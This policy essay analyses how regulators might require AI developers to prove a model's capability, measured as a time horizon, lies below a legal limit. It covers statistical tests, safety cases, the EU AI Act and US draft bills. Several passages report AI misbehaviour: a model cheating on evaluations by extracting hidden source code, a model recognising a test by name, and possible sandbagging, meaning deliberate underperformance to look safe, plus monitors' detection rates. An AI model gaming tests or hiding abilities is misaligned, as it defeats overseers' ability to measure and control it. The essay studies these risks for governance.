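The 14% figure for locked models comes from the simplest kind of presumed-above test, in which every attempt either succeeds or fails. Evaluators can use the same arithmetic for a dangerous capability. Let *p* be a model's success rate on some kind of task and *p*₀ the legal limit for that rate. The null hypothesis is that *p* is at or above *p*₀. A model exactly at the limit would fail *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ, so a developer whose model fails every attempt can reject the null hypothesis once:

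(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

That takes 59 attempts for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. A handy approximation is 3/*p*₀.

The 59-attempt test is cheap, but a single success sinks it. A model with a true success rate of 1%, well within a 5% limit, would succeed at least once in 59 attempts 45% of the time. The developer can improve its odds by committing in advance to more attempts and allowing a few successes:

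| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance that a 1% model passes a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, derive exact tests of this kind and a sequential version that lets evaluators stop early. After each attempt, the evaluators compare how probable the results so far would be at two success rates. With a 5% limit, they might pass the model once the results were 20 times as probable at 1% as at 5%, and stop without passing it once the results were ten times as probable at 5% as at 1%. A model that never succeeded would pass after 73 attempts, and each success would add about 40 more. A model with a true rate of 1% would need a little over 100 attempts on average, compared with 153 in the table's last row. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi say the sequential version needs up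 to 40% fewer attempts when the capability is truly absent, which would matter a lot if each attempt took a day.

They also give corrections for testing many capabilities at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of capabilities, so a developer testing ten of them against a 1% limit would need 528 clean attempts at each instead of 299. The Simes correction ranks the p-values and is less strict with the larger ones. A regulator needs neither correction if a model must pass all ten tests before release, as a generic drug must pass on both AUC and Cmax. It does need one if each pass lets the developer drop a separate safeguard, because ten tests at 5% give the developer ten chances to drop one wrongly.

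Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reached a similar but more favourable verdict on eight sets of safety prompts. Seven of the eight had at least 299 prompts, enough to support a claim of "below 1%" if the model gave no harmful answers, but none had more than 2,100, which is too few to support "below 0.1%". A model that gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts.

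A run on AdvBench with no successes supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the success rate, which still allows more than five successes per thousand attempts. Whether that is low enough depends on how many people will try and how bad one success would be. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop enlarging their benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

### What counts as one attempt?

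All these figures assume independent attempts. Suppose a model tries ten tasks six times each and fails every time. Sixty independent failures would support a claim of "below 5%". But if the model can either always or never do a given task, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound is 26%, the same as for ten single attempts.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), a study of whether verdicts on AI-written code change under an offline policy, reports no lost verdicts among 281 results from seven models. If those results were independent, the upper bound on the loss rate would be about 1.1%. Counting tasks instead, the study calculates that even no losses on any of the 91 tasks in its Go programming sample would give a bound of 3.24%, above the 3% it was testing for. It concludes that its clean result offers no assurance of safety.

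Developers' reports don't always include the data needed to calculate how often a model responds harmfully. Kaur's example is Anthropic's Claude 2, which gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts with a harmful response. A reader can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response, but can't calculate the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

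If an expert attacker sends a hundred messages, each informed by the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. That trial can still provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. That is about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses would give when deciding between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. These percentages are invented, and evaluators need a positive control to estimate the success rate against dangerous models. Kaur finds that laboratories often build models that could serve as this control but almost never report how often attacks on them succeed.

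### When a developer can't rule it out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public commitments on dangerous capabilities, contains a version of the presumed-above rule. As Anthropic describes the policy, a model needs stricter safeguards if it reaches a capability threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below one.

In May 2025 that rule shaped the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was concerned that the model might help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the stricter safeguards of the ASL-3 Standard. Opus 4 did clearly better on key evaluations, and Anthropic wrote that it therefore "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". It released the model with classifiers that block dangerous answers and rewards for people who find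 ways around them. It also limited how fast data can leave its systems, to make the model's weights harder to steal.

An undetermined result thus led to a release with extra protection, much like the middle course, where a regulator restricts a system while testing continues. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar decision three months later. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as if it could.

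These decisions show that developers can work with a presumption of danger when the consequences of an undetermined result are moderate. Anthropic had begun preparing the safeguards after Sonnet 3.7, and the main drawback for users was that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. The decisions are weaker evidence of how a company would interpret the same data if an undetermined result kept its product off the market. Neither company's announcement gave a numerical limit or a false-pass rate, and each company judged its own evidence. Anthropic also said that it had ruled out the need for still stronger protections, which is a negative claim that requires the same kind of proof.

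### Arguing from a measured horizon

METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in August 2025, tried to show that a model was below levels of concern. According to OpenAI, METR spent three weeks on it and tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to:

- speed up AI researchers more than tenfold
- mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development
- survive and spread on its own, outside human control

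METR thought these conclusions would probably hold even after another improvement as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's previous model, to GPT-5.

METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. It considered this far from sufficient for any of the three dangers. METR also checked that its tasks were hard enough to reveal a limit. It found at least seven that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that those failures were genuine.

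METR used an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. However, people who read some of the reasoning saw GPT-5 correctly identify one of METR's tests by name. METR accepted that a sufficiently capable model could fake the results, but thought this would take an unlikely leap in ability. OpenAI's assurances helped persuade METR that there had been no such leap. OpenAI said it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, hadn't directly trained the model to hide its reasoning, and knew of no techniques that would drastically improve performance.

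In November 2025, METR made the same kind of argument with more numbers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The model's horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, and the upper end of the interval was 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months. It resampled its data many times, calculated a growth rate from each sample, and projected the horizon forward, allowing for OpenAI having used similar models internally 60 days before release. The 97.5th percentile of these projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too short for the kinds of catastrophic risk it was assessing.

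The statistical part of this argument was strong, because the model's upper bound was less than a third of a level that METR still considered safe. The case for 20 hours was weaker, because it relied on two plausible arguments and not on a measurement of where the danger starts. METR reasoned that speeding up research tenfold would require almost complete automation, since checking AI-written code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. It also pointed out that AI agents tended to do worse in real work than on benchmarks.

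METR said it assumed OpenAI's assurances were true and hadn't verified them. It did have a positive control for part of the sandbagging check, because its monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of written sandbagging reasoning in an earlier dataset.

The margin also disappeared quickly. Within a few months, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper end of 66 hours. This doesn't refute a forecast about OpenAI, because the model came from a different developer and METR had expanded its tasks by then. But a regulator could no longer have ruled out that some frontier model had a horizon longer than 20 hours.

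### The premises of an inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation companies have long written them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines one in which a developer would argue that its model is incapable of enabling serious cyberattacks.

The argument starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a non-expert who uses the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It chooses the easiest of these, reasoning that a model that can't help with them can't help with harder ones. It then picks proxy tasks that are safe enough to test but similar enough to the real attack that failing them is evidence the model can't help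 with it. Finally, it compares the model's scores on these tasks with those of people at different skill levels.

At each step, Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", or reasons the claim might be wrong. For instance, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on, and a hostile government may improve the model with secret data that the evaluators don't have. Goemans and colleagues suggest guarding against the second by setting the capability threshold conservatively.

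More data can support only some of these premises:

| Premise | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The success rate on this kind of task is below the limit | A large enough sample of independent tasks |
| The evaluators brought out the model's full ability | Positive controls, but only for the kinds of hidden ability they imitate |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks would fail at the real attack | Experiments with people of known skill, and expert judgement |
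| The risk models include the easiest dangerous route | Expert judgement and outside review |
| What the developer says about training is true | Access to records, audits and penalties for lying |

The first premise is statistical, the second and third are partly so, and the last two are not. Goemans and colleagues assume some claims without evidence, including that they have identified every major reason an evaluation might miss an ability. They also don't try to prove that a model can't enable wholly new kinds of attack. They rely on the developer to watch for such attacks after release and take the model offline if necessary, but a developer can't take a model offline once its weights are public.

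The template treats each claim as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities in future. If an argument needs six independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 74%. A 5% false-pass rate on the test scores doesn't mean the whole argument has a 5% chance of being wrong.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that the law require developers to publish and justify every assumption behind an evaluation, and that outside experts review the justifications. If the experts find them inadequate, development should stop. This would apply the presumption of danger to the reasoning behind an evaluation as well as to its result.

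Barnett and Thiergart think some assumptions may be justifiable for misuse by people, because evaluators can have more access to the model than any attacker. Evaluators can fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored service. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this advantage. For systems that might cause harm on their own, Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumption that evaluators have found the full ability. They list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models, and say nobody can robustly justify one of these: that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them.

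Applied strictly, their proposal would halt the development of highly capable autonomous systems until evaluation improves, however good the test results were. Whether that counts against it depends on how dangerous the systems are. Drug regulators accept premises they can't prove, such as the constancy assumption, and compensate with cautious margins. But a margin protects only against errors of limited size, and would do little if the model had deliberately failed the test.

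A follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), argues that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities. The calculation with 299 attempts is consistent with this because it puts an upper bound on a success rate, for tasks like the ones tested and with the methods the evaluators used. Treating it as a bound on the model's capabilities requires the other premises in the table.

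### Do these arguments still work in 2026?

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol showed how one of those premises could overwhelm the statistics. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard tools. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, shown here against an imaginary 48-hour limit:

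| How METR scored cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Shown to be below 48 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | No |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, how it treated cheating changed the estimate only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, partly because the model had cheated on several of the long tasks that provided the most information.

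Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a leaderboard, where a model shouldn't gain from breaking the rules. Under a legal cap it favours the developer, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it without cheating. A cautious regulator could treat those attempts as missing data and require new ones on a repaired task.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. METR had replaced an upper bound with a comparison to existing models, and it didn't state a margin for that comparison. It also warned the public not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that depended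 on confidential information.

METR even treated the model's cheating as evidence in the model's favour. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this much open misbehaviour, it would probably also catch more serious kinds. It also reasoned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it could have learned to hide them. This is reasonable, but it leaves a regulator without a clear test, since both a high and a low rate of misbehaviour could be cause for concern.

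Inability arguments also stop working when models do well on the proxy tasks, because developers can no longer cite low scores as proof of safety. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes an early case. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the Lab-Bench questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts achieved. A high score like this doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

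*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". That is too sweeping when the model is weak and the threshold is high, since METR's data showed that GPT-5's time horizon was well below 24 hours. It is about right for the strongest models. If GPT-6 Astra can do a working week's worth of work, it is well past the 20 hours that METR judged safe in 2025, so a developer would need a higher threshold and a new reason to think that models below it are safe.

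Evaluators have begun to rely on other arguments. In a report, Anthropic judged the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage human work to be "very low, but not completely negligible", based on the model's limited capabilities and on evidence about its behaviour and the safeguards around it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to examine a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much they are speeding up its research. A developer could make a good case on all three counts for a system with a very long horizon, but that case wouldn't help it comply with a law that caps the horizon.

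## Could a regulator require developers to prove a horizon is below a limit?

The European Union's AI Act already presumes that some AI models pose a "systemic risk" and lets their developers argue otherwise. A general-purpose model normally falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page.

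The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of producing evidence on the developer. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, along with anything else that bears on the model's capabilities, such as its size and the tools it will use. The Commission then decides whether the arguments are strong enough to count as "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Safeguards don't count, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The developer's extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

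This resembles a presumed-above rule, but the limit moves because the Commission doesn't treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of capability. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was near the frontier in early 2026. By November, when the frontier had reached about a working week, the developer of a model with the same 12-hour horizon could plausibly have argued that the model was no longer among the most advanced, though it would have been just as capable of harm. The Commission also states no error rate, and a developer that loses the argument can still sell its model. It only has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

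It is unclear whether any developer has won such an argument. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but doesn't require a list of successful rebuttals. Enforcement is also new. The EU's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

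The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators to the AI Act's classification rules without new legislation, so it could use a time horizon to decide which models have systemic risk. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act has turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. A threshold in hours would make that category more definite. But the EU would need a different law to ban models above the threshold.

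### A US draft with the opposite burden

In the US, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would have to prove danger. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

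Under the draft bill described in Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

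| | EU presumption | Anthropic's draft | A presumed-above horizon limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must produce the proof | Developer | Government | Developer |
| What it must show | The model isn't among the most advanced | A large and imminent risk | The horizon is below the limit |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | Extra duties apply | The model stays available | The model stays off the market |

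Even if the government proved beyond doubt that a system had a long time horizon, that would probably not meet the test in Anthropic's draft, because the horizon describes what a system can do and the court would want evidence that something terrible was about to happen. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the draft, but the part it has called imprecise concerns state laws.

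Other US proposals would ask more of developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits and set duties according to the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In November, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. One of them, Celeste Maloy, said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

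These laws and proposals set thresholds for computation, company size, casualties and money. None sets a threshold for time horizon, so a legislature that wanted to cap time horizons would have to write much of the rule from scratch.

### A draft rule

Here is one way to write it, with eight hours again as an arbitrary limit:

1. A developer may not release an AI system until the regulator certifies that its 50% time horizon on software and research tasks is below eight hours.
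2. The regulator selects the tasks by a published rule and keeps the tasks themselves secret. At least 100 of them take skilled people longer than eight hours.
3. The regulator times people who are skilled but new to the project, and its averages account for those who give up.
4. The regulator fixes the curve, a slope shared by all systems and the treatment of cheating before testing begins.
5. A system passes if its upper confidence bound, at a 5% false-pass rate and multiplied by 1.47 to allow for bias, is below eight hours.
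6. The regulator chooses the testers. Their result is void if they can't restore the hidden ability in locked copies of the system.
7. The developer registers every evaluation before it starts and reports every result.
8. A system that can't pass at eight hours but can pass at 16 may go to approved users, on the developer's own servers, for six months while testers collect more data.
9. A developer that changes a system's training, tools or computing budget must have it tested again, unless a comparison with the certified version shows that it is still below the limit.

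The bias allowance makes this rule strict. If testers measured a system as precisely as METR measured Claude Opus 4.1 (a standard error of 0.32), the system would have a 90% chance of passing if its true horizon were about two hours. Without the allowance, it would have the same chance at about three hours. Lowering the false-pass rate has a smaller effect. Cutting it from 5% to 1% would reduce the highest passing estimate from 4.7 hours to 3.8, while the allowance alone reduces it to 3.2. The regulator should therefore put a lot of effort into measuring human completion times accurately, because accurate times would justify a smaller allowance.

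An eight-hour limit would also take the leading systems off the market. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, with an interval of 20 to 80 hours, its upper bound at a 5% false-pass rate is about 72 hours. To keep it on sale, a legislature would have to set the limit above that, or above about 105 hours with the allowance.

### Counting every attempt

A 5% false-pass rate applies to one evaluation. A system exactly at the limit that goes through ten independent evaluations will pass at least one of them with probability:

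1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Until 2009, generic drug companies could repeat a study until it succeeded and submit only the success. The FDA then began requiring them to submit their failed studies too. Companies may still try again after a failure, but if a success came after nine failures, reviewers can now see that and ask what changed.

AI developers could repeat tests more easily, since an evaluation takes weeks and needs no volunteers. But the 40% figure assumes new tasks each time, and repeated runs on the same tasks share most of their error. If the total standard error were 0.32, and variation between runs alone had a standard error of 0.1, ten runs on one suite would raise the chance of a false pass from 5% to about 11%. A developer could raise it further by training ten slightly different versions and submitting whichever scored lowest.

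The reporting rule therefore has to define what counts as the same system, much as the FDA's rule depends on what counts as the same formulation. It could use the definition in the Commission's guidelines, which treat everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, as part of the same model's life. Renaming a version then wouldn't erase its failures, and a developer that wanted a clean record would have to pay for another large training run.

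The regulator could go further and combine all the results. Suppose a system with a true horizon of six hours goes through ten evaluations, each with new tasks. It has only a 22% chance of passing any one of them, but about an 88% chance of passing on the combined data, because the standard error falls to about 0.10. A system at the limit would still pass only 5% of the time. The developer would have to commit to the number of evaluations in advance, because stopping as soon as the combined result was favourable would give it extra chances to pass. Alternatively, it could use a sequential test like the one Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derived, which allows early stopping.

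None of this helps if a developer runs unregistered tests and hides them. Access to computing records and protection for employees who report such tests would make hiding them harder. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool for the AI Act, according to Mätzler.

### Who runs the tests?

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's draft would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act has standards and licensing for them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects such auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

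Under a capability cap, an evaluator could please the developers that hire it by not testing very thoroughly. The regulator could prevent this by charging developers a fee and assigning the testers itself. It could also pay a second team to look for ability that the first team missed, with a bonus for finding tools or prompts that raise the measured horizon by, say, 25%.

The testers would still need help from the developer, which knows the system best. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. The Commission's detailed rules require each demand to set a deadline and specify the tools and technical means the developer must provide. A horizon law would need similar powers, with penalties for developers that withhold tools they use themselves.

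A regulator could also easily check the certified horizon against the developer's advertising. If a company certifies a horizon of three hours and then tells customers its system can handle week-long projects, it should have to explain the difference. Both statements could be true, since some week-long projects are easier than others, but the regulator would have good reason to order another test.

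### A looser limit before release

The draft rule's temporary 16-hour limit follows the FDA's approach to diabetes drugs, which had to rule out a large increase in heart risk before approval and a smaller one afterwards. The table shows the chance of passing each stage, without the bias allowance. The first stage assumes an estimate as precise as Opus 4.1's. The second adds enough new tasks, for a total of about 1,800 instead of 170, to give a system with a six-hour horizon a 90% chance of passing.

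| True horizon | Before release: rule out 16 hours | After release: rule out 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 92% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 70% | 5% |
| 10 hours | 43% | Under 0.01% |
| 16 hours | 5% | Almost 0% |

A developer whose system has a six-hour horizon would have a 92% chance of getting it to some customers at the first stage, compared with 22% if it had to rule out an eight-hour horizon straight away. But 43% of systems with a ten-hour horizon would also reach customers for six months. That might be acceptable for a system hosted on the developer's own servers, because the regulator can order it switched off, but not for one whose weights anyone can download. The draft rule therefore allows the looser limit only for hosted systems.

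The second stage is more complicated for AI systems than for drugs because people keep finding better tools and prompts for a model after its release, while a tablet's chemistry doesn't improve. If these raised the six-hour system's horizon by 30%, to 7.8 hours, its chance of passing the second stage would fall from 90% to about 8%. A developer could object that the system it submitted was lawful, and the regulator could answer that users now have a more capable one. If the purpose is to limit what people can do with the system, the later measurement should count, and developers would have to apply with a horizon far enough below the limit to allow for later improvements.

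### When does an upgrade need a new test?

Developers update their systems often, and a full evaluation for every update would be slow and expensive. But comparing each version only with the one before would let small increases in the horizon add up.

Comparing every update with the last certified version avoids this, and the result of the full test determines how much longer an update's horizon can be. Suppose a system's estimated horizon was three hours, with a standard error of 0.3. Its upper bound at a 2.5% false-pass rate is 5.4 hours. An updated version would still be below the eight-hour limit if its horizon was less than about 1.48 times the certified version's (8 divided by 5.4). The developer could show this by running both versions on the same tasks and testing the ratio at another 2.5%. An error in either test could let an unlawful system pass, so the overall false-pass rate is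 at most 5%. With the bias allowance, the permitted ratio would be almost 1, so upgrades would need a full test.

The comparison between versions should need fewer tasks than a full evaluation, but it would have to cover changes in tools and computing budgets as well as training. The developer should also need a new certificate after a fixed period, such as a year, even if it has changed nothing, because outside tools may have improved.

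### Why put the burden on developers?

In *Affirmative Safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to present positive evidence that they are keeping risks below thresholds set by regulators. That evidence would cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the developer's security and emergency plans. A horizon limit would be much narrower. It would test only one property of the system, so a developer would get no credit for a good emergency plan.

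An advantage of a narrow limit is that the developer and the regulator can agree in advance on what would settle the matter. The argument about who should bear the burden of proof is the same for both approaches. The developer has the model, the records of its training and the people who know how to get the best performance from it. A government that had to prove danger would depend on the developer for most of its evidence.

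The case for a presumption against the developer depends on how much worse it is to wrongly release a system than to wrongly hold one back. If a wrongful release does 19 times as much damage, a regulator that wants to minimise expected damage should hold a system back whenever the probability that it is above the limit exceeds 5%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and there would be little reason to prefer such a presumption. These probabilities are about one particular system, and a false-pass rate doesn't supply them. Much of the disagreement over Anthropic's draft is about how the two mistakes compare. A court that considers only the harm from blocking a model leaves out the harm from wrongly releasing one.

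### Would the rule ban harmless systems?

A horizon limit requires developers to prove only that one quantity is below a number greater than zero, so the objection that nobody can prove a negative doesn't rule it out. A more serious problem is that a system could deliberately underperform on the test. It would then look safe whether the regulator presumes its horizon is above the limit or below it. Presuming that it's above at least lets the regulator refuse a certificate when the testers' own checks fail, without having to prove that the system was hiding anything.

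It is also true that wide confidence intervals would keep some lawful systems off the market. How often this happened would depend on how close they were to the limit. The table shows roughly how many tasks would give a system a 90% chance of passing at eight hours, assuming Opus 4.1's precision with 170 tasks and no bias allowance:

| True horizon | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 |
| 1 hour | 35 |
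| 2 hours | 80 |
| 4 hours | 310 |
| 6 hours | 1,800 |
| 7 hours | 8,400 |

A developer of a system with a 30-minute horizon could easily prove that it is below the limit. A confidence interval from 20 tasks would be rough, so a regulator might insist on 50, but a small company could still afford that if the regulator supplied the tasks. Many narrow systems wouldn't need a test at all. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that can only transcribe speech or play chess from the rules for general-purpose models, even if their training used a large amount of computation, and a horizon law could copy that exclusion. The law would have to deal separately with narrow systems that are dangerous in their own field, such as a tool for designing toxins, because a horizon on software tasks doesn't measure that danger.

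The objection is strong for a frontier developer with a seven-hour system. Few companies would collect 8,400 tasks, so in practice the law would ban the system even though it is within the limit. A legislature can defend this only if it thinks the danger above eight hours is great enough to justify losing some systems below it. Otherwise, it should raise the limit. Reversing the burden of proof would be a worse solution, because a 16-hour system would then stay on sale about 30% of the time if its horizon were measured as precisely as Opus 4.1's.

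### Would the tests keep up?

METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, and a warning about the suite's upper range followed in May, so critics can reasonably ask how a statute could rely on such a suite. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, arguing that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist".

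A task suite for enforcing a fixed limit doesn't have to keep up with the best AI systems. METR wants to measure those systems, so it needs longer tasks every time they improve. A regulator with an eight-hour limit needs tasks around and above eight hours, and those remain useful even after the best systems reach 40 hours. A system that completes nearly all of them fails the test, and the regulator doesn't need to know its exact horizon.

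Fixed tasks can still leak, and a developer that learned which ones were on the test could train its system to fail them. The regulator would have to replace some tasks regularly, and it could check the new tasks against the old ones by testing older systems on both.

People would have to time the new tasks. Timing 100 tasks of 24 hours each, with four people per task, would take 9,600 hours and cost about $1.4 million at $150 an hour. For a limit of 100 hours, the regulator might want 100 tasks of 300 hours each, which would take 120,000 hours and cost $18 million. Both sums are small for a national regulator, but each person would need seven or eight weeks for a single 300-hour task, and that delay could be awkward if the limit had to change quickly.

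A law that set a horizon limit might need a way to update it. If the frontier horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in 18 months, which a legislature could easily take to pass a bill. Commenting on proposals in California, LawAI warned that a threshold can become both too loose and too strict, so that it might miss dangerous new systems while still covering old ones that no longer deserve attention. LawAI also expects legislators to leave out ways of updating thresholds unless somebody insists on them. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* tells developers that the Act's 10²⁵ threshold is "currently under review". A horizon law could let the regulator change the tasks and testing methods freely but require it to give public reasons for changing the limit.

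A US law might also face a constitutional challenge. thezvi's *RTFB*, a blog post about an earlier AI bill, quotes Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute calling that bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning a rule that requires official permission before someone may speak. Drugs normally need permission in advance, but US courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, which drugs are not. A developer would probably have a stronger free-speech argument for publishing a model's weights than for selling access to a hosted service. But proof in advance also matters most for published weights, because nobody can recall them.

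The presumption would also ban every system the law covers if no valid test suite existed, because no developer could prove that its system was below the limit. Some people would welcome a ban on the most capable systems, but a legislature should decide on it openly rather than discover it when the regulator misses a deadline. The law could start with the test that takes less work for weaker systems, which existing tasks can support. For systems near or above the limit, it would have to state whether developers must wait for a valid suite or may sell them with restrictions in the meantime.
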